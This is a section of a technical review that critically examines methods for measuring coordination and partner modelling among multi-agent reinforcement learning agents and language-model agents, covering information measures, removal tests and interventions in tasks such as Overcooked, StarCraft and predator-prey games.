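Action-action coupling, which measures dependence between simultaneous actions, and directed action information, which measures prediction from a teammate's past, often gave different results. Ten scenarios passed for directed action information but not for coupling. All five original Overcooked layouts passed for coupling, but only two passed for directed action information. Tessera and colleagues attribute the Overcooked result to rigid conventions about who stands where.

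Some of these results involve explicit communication rather than implicit coordination. Hanabi players can use a turn to give a hint, and agents can send messages in two of the three particle tasks. One of these is Speaker-Listener, where a speaker that can't move has to guide a listener to a goal that only the speaker can see. The third particle task, a cooperative navigation task called Simple Spread, has no message channel. For agents with memory trained by MAPPO, its normalised directed action information was about 0.12, meaning that a teammate's past removed about 12% of the remaining uncertainty about an agent's next action. This is not far below the value of more than 0.15 in Speaker-Listener, which depends on messages.

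Tessera and colleagues use the contrast between the two versions of Overcooked as a check on private information flow. In V1, both cooks see the whole kitchen. V2 hides some information from each cook, and the pass rate rises from one layout in five to nine in eleven. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a layout passed if any of its training set-ups did, and V2 had all four set-ups while V1 had only the two that used IPPO.

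The extra set-ups don't explain the whole difference. With IPPO alone, the highest normalised scores for private information flow ranged from 0.03 to 0.08 across the V1 layouts and from 0.09 to 0.11 across the six new V2 layouts. Of the five V1 layouts that V2 reuses, three scored higher in V2 and two stayed about the same. The measure therefore responds to something about hidden information. Scores may be higher in V2 because cooks there rely more on what they saw earlier, which is harder for the estimator to control for.

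### What it takes to pass

The audit's rule makes it easy to pass. A conventional test would require a score higher than, say, 95% of the shuffled scores, whereas the audit required only one above their average. If there were no real effect, and the estimate were equally likely to fall on either side of that average, one set-up would pass half of the time. With four independent set-ups, the chance that at least one passes would be

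$$1-\left(\tfrac12\right)^4\approx 94\%$$

With two set-ups, as in Overcooked V1, the pass rate would be 75%. These figures aren't the audit's actual error rates, because the set-ups are related and the estimator may be biased differently for real and shuffled data. Four of the five V1 layouts failed the test for private information flow, which would be very unlikely at a 75% pass rate. But the calculation shows that taking the best of several set-ups can make a pass more likely.

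Tessera and colleagues also took the highest score among the agents in each run. They call the procedure conservative because they report a property as absent only if no agent in any set-up shows it. A failure is therefore fairly strong evidence of absence, within the limits of what each measure can detect, but a pass is weaker evidence of presence because a team of ten passes even if only one member shows the property.

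Even a small effect can pass. All five Overcooked V1 layouts passed for action-action coupling with normalised scores of only 0.01 to 0.02. Some of these agents were reactive, so their true coupling should have been exactly zero.

The shuffled baseline may help explain such results. Shuffling an agent's actions breaks their connection with both its teammates and its own observations. If two cooks both respond to a finished soup, and the estimator only partly controls for what they see, some of their common response will look like coupling. The shuffled data contain no common response, so the real data score higher. The re-paired baseline would keep each agent's sequence of actions intact. With access to the policies, an analyst could go further and, at every recorded step, resample each agent's action independently from its own policy. Any coupling that remained in those data would be an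 error of the estimator.

The audit is also inconsistent about causes. According to its rule for directed action information, a pass indicates "genuine causal influence from past actions", but a later passage correctly describes the measures as quantifying statistical dependence, not causal relationships. Suppose a light turns red or green at random, and agent 1 sees it one step before agent 2. Each agent acts on the colour as soon as it sees it. Agent 1's past then predicts agent 2's next action perfectly, and agent 2's own past doesn't predict it at all, so the directed action information at that step is one bit. The leader and follower get the same score, but here agent 2 would have acted the same way without agent 1. To distinguish the two teams, a researcher would have to change what agent 1 does and see whether agent 2 responds.

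### Influence among pursuers

Before the audit, researchers had already used a simpler measure to study implicit signals. It comes from Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, who gave agents an extra reward for influencing each other. At each step, the algorithm compares another agent's action probabilities, given what the first agent actually did, with their average over the other things it could have done. For agents $k$ and $j$, the reward is

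$$c^k_t=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(a^j_t\mid a^k_t,s^j_t)\,\big\|\,p(a^j_t\mid s^j_t)\,\big]$$

where $s^j_t$ is what agent $j$ can see of the state. For example, suppose agent $j$ goes left with a probability of 90% after agent $k$'s actual move, but 50% on average over its possible moves. The influence is then about 0.53 bits. Averaged over many steps, this reward equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions, given the state.

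In Cleanup, the game with the orchard and the river, an agent trained with an added reward for influencing others moved only when it was going after an apple and otherwise stood still. A teammate that saw it move could tell that there was an apple outside its own field of view, and changed its plans. The players in this version also earned individual rewards for apples, so the example shows that agents can learn to signal through movement, but not that a shared reward alone would lead them to do so.

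Jaques and colleagues also introduced a measure that needs only recorded actions, called instantaneous coordination:

$$\mathrm{IC}=I(a^i_t;a^j_{t+1})$$

This measure is the mutual information between one agent's action and another's action at the next step. Unlike the influence reward, it doesn't use hypothetical actions or control for what the agents see.

Grupen and colleagues applied it to their pursuers. They call the result position-based social influence, because an agent's action determines its next position, which its teammates then see. Three pursuers chased an evader on a field whose opposite edges connect, so the evader could neither escape nor get stuck in a corner. The pursuers began training with a speed advantage, which the researchers gradually removed. During the first phase, the pursuers gathered experience by running straight at the evader, so they learned to chase before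 they had to coordinate.

The trained pursuers could catch the evader when moving at half its speed, whereas the comparison teams failed once they slowed to 80% of its speed. The trained pursuers' instantaneous coordination rose as they became slower relative to the evader, reaching as much as 0.375 bits per step. The comparison teams never exceeded 0.15 bits, and their scores stayed roughly the same at all speeds. Grupen and colleagues also counted high-influence steps, those with a score above the average for the whole chase. These usually made up 10–15% of steps, but nearly 30% for the trained pursuers at low speeds. The researchers conclude that the trained pursuers rely heavily on exchanging implicit signals.

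The scores are consistent with this conclusion but don't establish it, because all the pursuers see and chase the same evader. If it turns, they may all turn with it, so their actions will be related even if they ignore each other. One comparison team shows that this can happen. Its pursuers were programmed to run straight at the evader regardless of their teammates, yet their score rose slightly at the lowest speeds.

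In one such chase, the three pursuers happened to form a triangle around the evader for 60 steps. The evader zigzagged inside the triangle, and one pursuer kept switching between left and right as the shortest route to the evader changed. Grupen and colleagues call this effect "phantom coordination". Their trained pursuers also surrounded the evader, so the same effect may account for some of the 0.375 bits. An analyst can't simply subtract the programmed team's score, because the evader moves differently when the pursuers chase it differently.

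The measure also seems unreliable in the opposite direction, because a low score doesn't mean that agents ignore their teammates. Another comparison team followed a hand-written strategy called Pincer, which used the positions of all the pursuers at every step to keep the evader encircled. These pursuers responded to each other's positions, but they too scored no more than 0.15 bits.

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, describe a case where one agent responds strongly to another but the mutual information between their actions is zero. The agents play a game whose payoffs change at random each round. Agent 1 truthfully announces its action, and agent 2 chooses the best reply. In a simplified version, each round is either the matching game or the XOR game, with equal probability. Agent 2's reply depends on agent 1's action in every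 round, but the mutual information is zero because, over many rounds, each action by agent 1 precedes both replies equally often. If the analyst controls for which game the agents are playing, it rises to one bit.

The same can happen with movements, for example if an agent gives way to its teammate in narrow passages but follows it across open ground. Lowe and colleagues also trained agents whose messages predicted their own next actions but had no effect on the other agent. They therefore recommend measuring communication by changing the message and recording how the other agent's behaviour changes.

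### A guessing game without conversation

Researchers have also applied information measures to language models that work together without exchanging messages. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, had groups of ten agents play a number-guessing game that people had played in earlier studies. Each agent picks a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They don't see each other's guesses or know how many agents there are.

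The obvious strategy, guessing the middle of the remaining range each time, usually fails if every agent uses it. Suppose the target is 137. All ten agents guess 25, which totals 250 and is too high. They next guess 12, which totals 120 and is too low. After guessing 18, 15 and 13, they reach 14, which totals 140. Ten identical guesses add up to a multiple of ten, so the group can't reach 137 unless the agents guess differently, for example with seven guessing 14 and three guessing 13. As in the XOR game, agents that all do the same thing cannot succeed, except here when the target is divisible by ten.

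Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents under each of three conditions. In the plain condition, the prompt contained the rules, the agent's own past guesses, the group's feedback, and advice to guess the midpoint. In the persona condition, each agent also received a fictional character with a job and a personality. In the third condition, the prompt added an instruction to think about what the others might guess and what roles they might be playing, and to complement them. The models' weights didn't change during the game, so any adaptation came from the growing history in the prompt and not from reinforcement learning.

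One of Riedl's measures is synergy, meaning information that two agents provide together but neither provides alone. In the XOR game, for example, if both agents choose their jobs by tossing a coin, you can't predict whether the team scores from one agent's job, but you can from both. Riedl measured the synergy in the information that two agents' current guesses give about the same two agents' next guesses. A second measure was how well three agents' guesses together predicted how far the group would miss the target in the next round. A third test, which doesn't use information theory, compared statistical models to see whether agents differed consistently in how high they guessed or in how quickly they changed their guesses.

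| | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant synergy between pairs | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Three agents' guesses predict the next group error | No | No | Yes |
| Lasting differences between agents | Fewest | More | Most |

Riedl concludes that the instruction to think about others turns a collection of agents into an integrated group with complementary roles. The differences between agents are good evidence that prompts can affect who does what. But the third prompt told agents to consider roles and complement the group, so these roles didn't arise from the task alone. The success rate also didn't differ significantly between the three conditions, so more differentiated groups were not clearly better at the game.

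Synergy was least common in the condition that Riedl considers the most coordinated. Riedl explains this by arguing that a group needs both synergy and redundancy, which is information that several agents share. In a regression, neither predicted success on its own, but the combination did ($p=0.014$). Riedl also tested whether the third prompt improved performance by increasing synergy, but the result fell just short of the usual threshold for significance ($p=0.053$).

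The results also depend on how Riedl removes the agents' ordinary reactions to feedback. The main analysis sorted guesses into two categories, high and low. In a check with three categories, Riedl removed a straight-line trend from each agent's guesses and found significant synergy in the plain and persona conditions, but not in the third ($p=0.991$). When Riedl instead compared the guesses with those of simulated agents that simply follow the midpoint strategy, only the third condition had significant synergy ($p=0.025$). Riedl considers this the stricter test and attributes the third condition's earlier non-significant result to sparse data, but because the finding reverses with the choice of baseline, it only weakly supports either conclusion.

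Two kinds of shuffling were meant to locate the source of any coordination. One swaps guesses between agents within a round, which keeps the group's total but breaks the link between an agent and its usual behaviour. The other disrupts timing, but the main text and appendix describe it differently. In the main text, it keeps each agent's own pattern over time and breaks the alignment between agents. In the appendix, it moves short blocks of rounds for all agents together, which would keep the agents aligned and break up their individual patterns. A result above the level found after this second shuffle could therefore reflect each agent's own habits over time as well as its adjustment to the others.

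The agents never saw an individual teammate's guess, so they couldn't work out what a particular teammate was doing and could adapt only to the group's total. Riedl notes this and cautions that synergy doesn't imply sophisticated cognition, but elsewhere attributes the sharper roles to agents predicting each other. The main evidence for that is the agents' written reasoning. For example, one agent wrote that it chose 8 partly to cover the lower numbers in case others picked 9 or 10. This shows that the agents considered others in general terms, but not that such reasoning determined their guesses.

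Thinking about the others could also hinder agents. When Riedl repeated the experiment with other models, agents based on Qwen3, which reasons at length before answering, sometimes got caught in reasoning loops. They couldn't reconcile the midpoint strategy with feedback that also depended on everyone else's guesses, and some got stuck trying to predict what the others would predict.

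## Removal tests: coordination by agents that cannot see or remember

Researchers can also find out what a team relies on by removing it. They train agents that can't see their teammates, can't see anything, or can't remember what they saw, and check how well the team still does. If a team succeeds even though its members can't perceive one another, then agents can do that task without reading each other's intentions.

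The agents must also lack indirect information. Tessera and colleagues (2025) note that agents can form a partner model from changes in their own location or orientation alone, as some agents in Overcooked do. An agent that can't see its teammate may still notice that something is blocking its way.

An open-loop policy rules this out because it observes nothing. *A Pontryagin Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that such a policy can still solve a task perfectly if nothing disturbs the system. The same is true of teams. If every episode starts in the same state and neither the environment nor the agents behave randomly, even a team whose members watch each other closely will produce the same episode every time, and agents that only replayed the team's actions would score just as well.

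### StarCraft battles from a script

In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) used this idea to examine the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, in which each agent controls one unit in a battle against the game's built-in AI. In the original version, every battle on a given map began with the same units in the same places. Ellis and colleagues trained open-loop agents, which received only their own identity and the time step, and compared them with agents that had the usual observations. They used MAPPO first, then also tried QMIX on the maps that the open-loop MAPPO agents didn't completely solve. QMIX combines the agents' separate value estimates into one for the team.

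| Result of the open-loop agents | Maps |
|---|---|
| As good as agents with observations (MAPPO) | 2s3z, 3s5z, 1c3s5z, bane_vs_bane |
| High win rates, but well below agents with observations (MAPPO) | 8m_vs_9m, 27m_vs_30m |
| Learned nothing with MAPPO, did well with QMIX | 2c_vs_64zg |
| No good policy with either algorithm | 5m_vs_6m, 6h_vs_8z, 3s5z_vs_3s6z, corridor |

The open-loop agents did significantly worse overall, so observations help on many maps. But on the maps in the first row, a team can win without its members seeing each other.

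These agents still had some information about the enemy. Like the others, they received a list of currently available actions, which includes an attack only if its target is within range. If every agent attacks the lowest-numbered enemy on its list, they will all fire on enemy 1 and, once it dies, switch to enemy 2, without knowing what their teammates are doing. Some of the open-loop wins may therefore depend on reactions to the enemy, but the wins are still good evidence that agents don't need to watch their teammates to win on those maps.

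Ellis and colleagues also blanked out all information about the battle and had a network predict the value estimates of trained QMIX teams. On all the maps they tested except 5m_vs_6m, the typical error was below 12% of the average value. They conclude that these maps don't require complex reactions. This is weaker evidence than the open-loop wins, because even a team that reacted to everything would have predictable values if each battle went much like the last.

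In the revised benchmark, SMACv2, unit types and starting positions vary randomly between battles, and each type has its own sight and attack range. Open-loop agents failed to learn a good policy on any of the new maps, including those where MAPPO and QMIX agents that received observations often won.

Agents in SMACv2 therefore have to observe something, but not necessarily each other. An agent might need to know only what kind of unit it controls and where the enemies are. Ellis and colleagues also designed a harder variant in which, at the recommended setting, only the first agent to spot an enemy can see it. The others would have to work out where it is from their teammate's behaviour. Teams struggled to reach modest win rates in this variant, although they sometimes came close to solving the same battles when every agent could see all enemies in range. Standard training apparently taught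 the agents little about reading a teammate's behaviour, which would help here. It is unknown how much of the gap a perfect team could close without messages.

### When seeing a teammate helps

*Centralized Permutation Equivariant Policy for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Bollig and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a simulated warehouse where an agent does need to see its teammate. Two robots, A and B, have to collect two shelves, and which shelf A should go to depends on where B is. If A can't see B, it can't tell the two situations apart, so it will sometimes go to the wrong shelf.

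How much agents lose by not seeing each other depends on how the researcher measures success. Take two agents on a line with landmarks at −5 and +5, starting at independent random points between them. If agent 1 always goes left and agent 2 always goes right, they cover both landmarks in every episode without seeing each other, and travel 10 units in total on average. If they can see each other, whichever agent is further left can go left and the other can go right, which cuts the average total by a third, to about 6.7 units. A test that measured only coverage would show no benefit from sight, because the agents already cover both landmarks without it. To save this distance, the agents only need to compare their positions, not infer where the other is heading.

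### The Prediction Game

Tessera and colleagues (2025) designed a game in which four agents, arranged in a ring, score only by predicting their teammates' actions. At each step, each agent sees what its two neighbours did at the previous step, chooses one of four actions, and predicts what each of the other three agents is choosing at that moment. All four share a reward that rises with the number of correct predictions.

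The agents learned independently, with separate networks. Some had recurrent networks, which carry a memory from step to step, and others were reactive. Tessera and colleagues also trained blind versions of both, which received no observations, not even the time step or their own past actions. The table gives average scores over ten random seeds, first for the four agents that trained together and then after programmed agents replaced two of them.

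| | Recurrent | Reactive | Blind recurrent | Blind reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original team | 9.97 | 9.59 | 8.94 | 9.23 |
| Two agents replaced | 4.80 | 4.04 | 4.57 | 4.62 |

The blind agents scored 90% and 96% as high as the corresponding agents that could see. This is possible because the agents choose both their actions and their predictions. If all four always choose action 2 and predict action 2 for everyone else, every prediction is correct. The trained agents stuck to particular patterns of action, which became a convention.

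The agents that could see may have relied on the same kind of convention. Tessera and colleagues found little mutual information between these agents' observations and actions, or between their memory and actions, and concluded that the agents had learned to ignore both. But as with fixed roles, a score near zero can't show whether they had, because their teammates' behavior varied too little to give them much to respond to.

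The replacement test provides the missing variation. The programmed newcomers worked through the four actions in a fixed cycle, whatever their teammates did. All four kinds of team fell to between 42% and 51% of their original scores. That is about what one would expect if the two remaining agents kept to their convention. Each would still predict the other correctly, and would be right about each newcomer a quarter of the time by luck, which makes half of its predictions correct:

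$$\frac{1+\tfrac14+\tfrac14}{3}=\frac12$$

This comparison is rough because it counts only the remaining agents' predictions. More tellingly, the agents that could see did not outperform the blind ones by more than chance could explain. Each newcomer repeated its action for several steps before changing it, so an agent could have done fairly well by predicting that a neighbour would repeat its last action. The agents that could see had the information needed to use this rule, but the teammates they trained with had given them no reason to learn it.

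Tessera and colleagues then trained new agents from scratch alongside two programmed partners. At step $t$, such a partner chooses the action

$$a(t)=\left(c+\left\lfloor \tfrac{t}{k}\right\rfloor+\varphi\right)\bmod 4$$

where $c$ is a constant that depends on the partner's position in the team, $k$ is the number of steps for which it repeats each action, and $\varphi$ is a random whole number from 0 to $k-1$, drawn afresh for each episode. With $c=0$, $k=3$ and $\varphi=1$, the partner plays 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 0, 0, 0 and so on. The learning agents can't influence these choices or know in advance where the cycle will start, so no convention will help them.

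For a partner with $k=3$, a blind agent can be right at most a third of the time, even if it counts the steps. A reactive agent that sees the partner's last action can predict a repeat and be right two thirds of the time. An agent with memory can also track when the next change is due and make no mistakes after the first step. The results followed the same order, with recurrent agents learning to predict their partners well, reactive agents doing worse, and blind agents failing. Actions now had much higher mutual information with both observations and memory.

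The networks and the learning algorithm were the same as before, so a lack of capacity can't explain why the first agents relied on convention. The task determined which solution they learned. A researcher who finds no sign of partner modelling in a task with an easy convention therefore learns little about what those agents could do in a different task.

The second group, however, learned a quite limited partner model. It tracks the partner's place in a cycle, but the partner has no goal to infer, and predicting its behavior is much like predicting when a traffic light will change.

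### Agents without memory

Removing only an agent's memory is a milder test. Tessera and colleagues included it in their 2026 audit of 37 scenarios, comparing recurrent and reactive teams matched by task, algorithm and random seed. The recurrent teams scored significantly higher in 16 scenarios: all three particle tasks, all 12 StarCraft-style battles and only one of the other 22. At the usual 5% threshold, one false positive in 22 tests would be unsurprising, so there is little evidence that memory helped outside the first two groups. In the Overcooked layout Asymmetric Advantages, the median difference was 220 points in favour of the reactive teams.

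The audit also measured whether an agent's history helps predict its action once the analyst knows its current observation. By this measure, trained policies encoded some history in all 37 scenarios. Agents can carry information from the past that makes no difference to their reward, but the estimates are also prone to error. In the 3s5z battle, reactive agents trained with IPPO had a normalised score of 0.07 on this measure, although the true value for a reactive agent is zero. Recurrent agents trained with MAPPO scored only 0.05. The comparison of rewards is therefore more reliable than this measure.

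Memory raised the team's return by 2.5 points in cooperative navigation. Memory lets agents work out which way their teammates are moving, so the gain could come from better collision avoidance, without any inference about goals.

Researchers can also degrade an input instead of removing it. Tessera and colleagues added random noise to the observations of reactive agents in two particle tasks. The noise hurt performance more in cooperative navigation than in Simple Reference, a task with messages, so the navigating agents depended more on what they currently saw. But the noise affected the whole observation, so the loss could have come from misjudging landmarks as easily as from misjudging teammates.

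A reactive agent can still adapt to a teammate it sees, like the agents on a line that would change targets if their order changed. It can also respond to a teammate's much earlier actions if they left a visible trace. For example, a cook without memory that sees two onions in a pot can add the third without knowing who added the first two. *Learning Policies with External Memory* applies the same principle to a single agent, which changes its surroundings in ways that remind it of what it has done. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) finds that traces in the environment can reduce the memory an agent needs, and notes that they could come from another agent.

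A reactive team's success therefore shows only that the team does not need information that has disappeared from view, such as the route a teammate took to its current position. It does not show whether the agents adapt to each other.

### Unnecessary inputs and ignored inputs

If blind agents can win a battle in a removal test, observations are unnecessary for winning it. Agents with observations may still use them, because the blind agents were trained separately and may have found a different solution.

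Researchers who study language models have tested this inference. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. Models that see only the hypothesis do surprisingly well on some datasets, because the people who wrote the hypotheses left clues in their wording. Many researchers therefore suspected that models given both sentences ignored the premise.

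In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this with the model RoBERTa. On one standard dataset, it was right 70% of the time when given only the hypothesis and 91% of the time when also given the premise. They picked examples a simple model had answered correctly and rewrote the premise so that the correct answer changed. For example, the hypothesis that a girl is riding her ox in a desert contradicts a premise in which she walks an ox through a green field, but follows from one in which the ox carries her across the Sahara. A model that ignored the premise would give the same answer both times.

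Srikanth and Rudinger made 600 such changes, half of them in a related dataset where they edited a different part of the context. The model given the full input usually changed its answer correctly. Its accuracy was between 75% and 90% for seven of the eight kinds of change, but only 42% when the correct answer went from "neither" to "implies". They conclude that a good score on partial input is a warning that a model might be ignoring the rest, but doesn't prove that it is. A broader follow-up, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), found that models given the full input sometimes rely on the shortcut, depending on the task and the data, so researchers have to check each case.

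The Prediction Game includes such a check for teams. Blind agents did well, so the observations were unnecessary. Agents that could see gained nothing from their observations when their teammates changed, which suggests that they had ignored what they saw. The open-loop StarCraft results establish only that observations were unnecessary. On 3s5z, for instance, agents with normal observations might still follow their teammates' movements closely, even though a team without those observations wins just as often.

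One could instead blank out part of a trained agent's observation and see whether its behaviour changes. This tests the agent itself, but the result is easy to misread. In cooperative navigation, where agents observe relative positions, replacing a teammate's position with zeros would make the teammate appear to be at the agent's own location. The agent might swerve to avoid a collision, and a researcher could mistake this for evidence that it normally uses its teammate's position to choose a landmark.

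## Interventions: changing what a teammate does and watching the others

An experimenter can change what an agent's teammate does instead of altering the agent's input. The agent's observations then stay accurate, and any change in its behaviour is evidence that it depends on the teammate. *MACIE* (2025) defines such an intervention as overriding one agent's decisions to set its actions, while the other agents and the environment respond as usual.

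Interventions are especially useful when agents pursue the same target. As with Grupen and colleagues' pursuers, two predators that ignore each other may still turn together because both follow the prey. The prey is a confounder, a common cause that makes their movements look connected. An analyst can try to control for the prey's position, but this works only if the log includes everything that affects both predators. If the experimenter instead steers predator 1 without regard to the prey, the prey no longer determines both movements, so any remaining connection must come from predator 1's effect on predator 2.

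### Convergent cross mapping

In *Measuring collaborative emergent behavior in multiagent reinforcement learning*, Barton, Waytowich and colleagues (2018) applied this idea to predators trained with MADDPG. They used convergent cross mapping, a method from ecology for finding causes in recorded data, to measure the steered predator's effect on the others.

The method relies on a theorem by the mathematician Floris Takens. If $x$ affects $y$ in a deterministic system, the theorem implies that the history of $y$ contains enough information to recover $x$. To test whether predator 1's position $x$ affects predator 2's position $y$, an analyst would take these steps, which Ye, Deyle and colleagues (2015), in *Distinguishing time-delayed causal interactions using convergent cross mapping*, describe in general form:

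1. Describe each moment $t$ by the last $E$ values of $y$, taken $\tau$ steps apart: $\mathbf{y}(t)=\big(y(t),\,y(t-\tau),\dots,\,y(t-(E-1)\tau)\big)$.
2. For a given moment, find the other moments at which predator 2 had moved in the most similar way.
3. Look up where predator 1 was at those moments, and combine these positions into an estimate of where it is now.
4. Do this for many moments and correlate the estimates with predator 1's true positions.
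5. Repeat the procedure with more of the recording. If the influence is real, the correlation should rise as closer matches become available. This rise is the "convergence" in the method's name.

The analyst estimates where the influencing agent was from the movements of the agent it affects. Suppose predator 2 always drifts towards predator 1. When predator 2 has just drifted left, predator 1 was probably on the left, so predator 2's path contains information about predator 1's. If predator 2 ignores its teammate, the estimate will be little better than a guess.

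A shared cause can produce false positives with this method too. In *The limitations of non-mechanistic methods for characterizing pathogen-pathogen interactions*, Kramer, Pirikahu and colleagues (2026) simulated outbreaks of two viruses that both spread more easily in winter. When neither virus affected the other, convergent cross mapping correctly found no interaction only 33% of the time. Granger causality and transfer entropy, two methods based on predicting one series from another's past, did no better. *Limits to Causal Inference with State-Space Reconstruction for Infectious Disease* also reports false interactions between independent strains when one of them resembled the seasonal driver.

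If $x$ controls $y$ almost completely, the two become synchronised, and the method can wrongly indicate that $y$ also affects $x$. Ye and colleagues show that timing can often reveal the true direction, because the affected series best matches past values of its cause.

Two predators can move in related ways because both are responding to the prey, much as the two viruses can rise and fall together because both respond to winter. Barton and colleagues recognised this problem, so they intervened on one predator before applying the method.

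### Three teams and a double pendulum

In their task, three predators chased one prey on a bounded field. The prey had 33% higher acceleration and a 25% higher top speed than any predator, so a lone predator had little chance of catching it. All three predators earned the same reward whenever any of them touched the prey.

Barton and colleagues compared three teams of predators. The "Chasers" accelerated straight towards the prey and ignored each other. The "Spring" predators also headed for the prey, but simulated spring forces tied their positions and velocities together, so each predator's movement depended on its teammates by design. The third team learned with MADDPG, as did the prey in all three cases. Training lasted 100,000 episodes of 25 steps each.

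The researchers replaced one predator's behaviour with the movement of a double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from another. This movement follows fixed laws but is irregular and had nothing to do with catching prey. They then measured how much the modified predator influenced the unmodified ones over ten episodes of 2,000 steps for each team.

| Team | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Influence of the modified predator |
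|---|---|---|---|
| Chasers | 1.85 | 0.66 | Indistinguishable from zero |
| Spring | 4.29 | 0.92 | Strong |
| MADDPG learners | 13.70 | 2.57 | Barely above the Chasers |

The learners scored over seven times as much as the Chasers, but the modified predator influenced them barely more than it influenced the Chasers. In the follow-up proposal *Coordination-driven learning in multi-agent problem spaces*, Barton, Waytowich and Asher (2018) described the learners' coordination as almost indistinguishable from that of agents forced to act independently.

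(The paper describes the rewards as "log scaled", which can't be right if it is also right that the learners earned roughly ten times as much as the others. On a natural logarithmic scale, the gap between 1.85 and 13.70 would be a factor of about 140,000. The figures make more sense as ordinary rewards.)

A high score is therefore weak evidence that agents respond to each other. The learners may have been better at predicting the prey, or each may have learned to approach from its own side. Strong influence does not make a team good either, since the Spring predators earned less than a third of the learners' reward. Barton and colleagues still proposed rewarding agents for influence during training, although they expected maximising it would make agents swing back and forth in response to each other and neglect the task.

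The finding that the learners had little influence on each other is less certain. It comes from ten episodes per team in a single task, and the test episodes were 80 times as long as those in training. The learners had also never had a teammate that swung like a pendulum. They might ignore such movements but respond when a teammate cuts off the prey's escape, which this test did not include.

The Spring team also shows only that the method can detect a strong, constant connection. If a predator adjusts its course just once, at the decisive moment, that adjustment is much harder to detect in 2,000 steps of position data. *Data-driven causal analysis of observational biological time series* notes that such methods can miss real influence as well as report influence that isn't there.

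Even the Chasers' score of about zero raises doubts about the method's sensitivity. The prey had learned to avoid predators, so it presumably avoided the modified one too. Because the Chasers followed the prey, the pendulum should have affected them indirectly. Either this effect was very small, or the method missed it.

### Changing only what one agent perceives

A later method from the same US Army laboratory excludes indirect effects. *State-Space Perturbation to Assess Multi-Agent Coordination* (Zaroukian, Fernandez and Asher, 2024) describes how to change the teammate's position in one agent's observation while leaving everything else, including the prey's position, as it was. The researcher then compares the action the agent's network outputs for the altered observation with its action for the true one.

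For each predator in a MADDPG team, the researchers shifted the apparent position of one teammate at a time by five different amounts, horizontally, vertically or both. With two teammates, this gave 30 altered observations per time step, before they discarded any that placed the teammate outside the field. This is a gentler change than replacing the position with zeros, because a teammate could plausibly occupy most of the altered positions.

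The method measures the effect as a percentage change in the predator's velocity, which exaggerates changes at low speeds. An increase of 0.02 counts as 200% when the starting velocity is 0.01, but only 2% when it is 1.00. The method removes extreme values to reduce this problem.

Zaroukian and colleagues treat a changed action as a sign that the agent coordinates with its teammate. This inference is too strong, because almost any network, even an untrained one, changes its output slightly when an input changes. The agent might also just be avoiding a collision. A more informative test would compare the change with an untrained network's and check whether the agent alters its target or only its path.

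### Concept bottleneck policies

Such changes are easier to interpret if the network is built to make them meaningful. Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, trained agents whose networks first estimate named facts, called concepts, and then choose an action from those estimates alone. In a kitchen game, the concepts included each cook's position and orientation, whether it was carrying a tomato, a dish or soup, and how far the soup had cooked. An experimenter can overwrite one estimate, such as the direction a teammate is facing, and measure the effect on the team's reward.

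Training minimises a combination of two errors:

$$L=L_{\text{RL}}+\lambda L_{C}$$

where $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the usual reinforcement-learning objective, $L_C$ measures how wrong the concept estimates are, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy matters. The simulator supplies the correct values during training. Agents receive no reward for accurate estimates, so they have no incentive to seek out situations that are easy to describe.

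Grupen trained ten policies with $\lambda=0.1$ in a kitchen that had ingredients and tools on both sides, so cooks could work together or separately. In one pair, one cook brought tomatoes to the pot while the other handled the dishes and delivered the soup. When Grupen overwrote everything the cooks estimated about each other, their reward collapsed. The same change made no difference to another pair, who worked independently on opposite sides. In a different kitchen, a counter separated the cooks, so they had to pass items across it. Overwriting the estimates there reduced the reward to near zero for every policy, as expected if the test detects dependence on a teammate.

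Grupen then overwrote one fact at a time for pairs that worked together, and only the teammate's orientation mattered. When Grupen trained new policies without orientation on the list, they depended on whether the teammate was carrying soup. Grupen concludes that these agents coordinate through narrow, brittle conventions, which may be one reason trained agents often fail with new partners.

A fixed orientation might have disrupted the network because it was unusual. Grupen therefore repeated the test with the network's own average estimate for the direction the teammate faced most often, and then with that estimate rotated to other directions. The reward fell in every case. This makes it less likely that unusual values alone explain the drop, but a common value could still be part of an unusual combination. For example, a cook might often face the pot, but never while holding soup at the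 serving window.

Another possibility is that the estimates contain more than their names suggest. Training rewards the whole network for good actions, so the network could encode other useful information in the number meant to represent orientation. Grupen checked for this in a different game, Clean Up, by replacing every estimate with the true value. The reward fell slightly, which suggests that the estimates contained a little extra information. If the kitchen agents' estimates did too, overwriting "orientation" could have removed something besides orientation.

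Even if the labels are accurate, the kitchen agents don't need to infer a teammate's goal. Orientation and carried soup are facts about the present, and the networks had no memory. An agent could react to a visible cue by following a rule such as "fetch a dish when the other cook faces the pot".

### Lazy agents and misleading effects

Grupen also used the method to look for agents that contribute nothing, by overwriting an agent's estimates about itself. An agent that doesn't know where it is is unlikely to do useful work, so if the team's reward stays the same, the agent was probably not helping. The reward fell sharply in a pair where both cooks worked, but overwriting the estimates of a cook that never moved had no effect. In a third pair, only one cook was productive but both shared a workspace. The reward fell slightly, possibly because the unproductive cook started getting in the way.

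The test could make a useful blocker look like a lazy agent if the blocker keeps standing in the right place without its estimates. Combining the test with removing the agent altogether would be safer.

In Clean Up, a version of the apple-and-river game in which agents' own interests can conflict, agents 1 and 2 seemed to depend on each other. When Grupen overwrote various concepts, their rewards changed together, and the two agents ended up closer to each other and idle more often. Grupen then compared the effects of all the interventions and looked for those with similar patterns across the agents. This analysis linked two of agent 1's estimates, the location of the nearest pollution and the direction agent 4 was facing, but found no direct link between agents 1 and 2.

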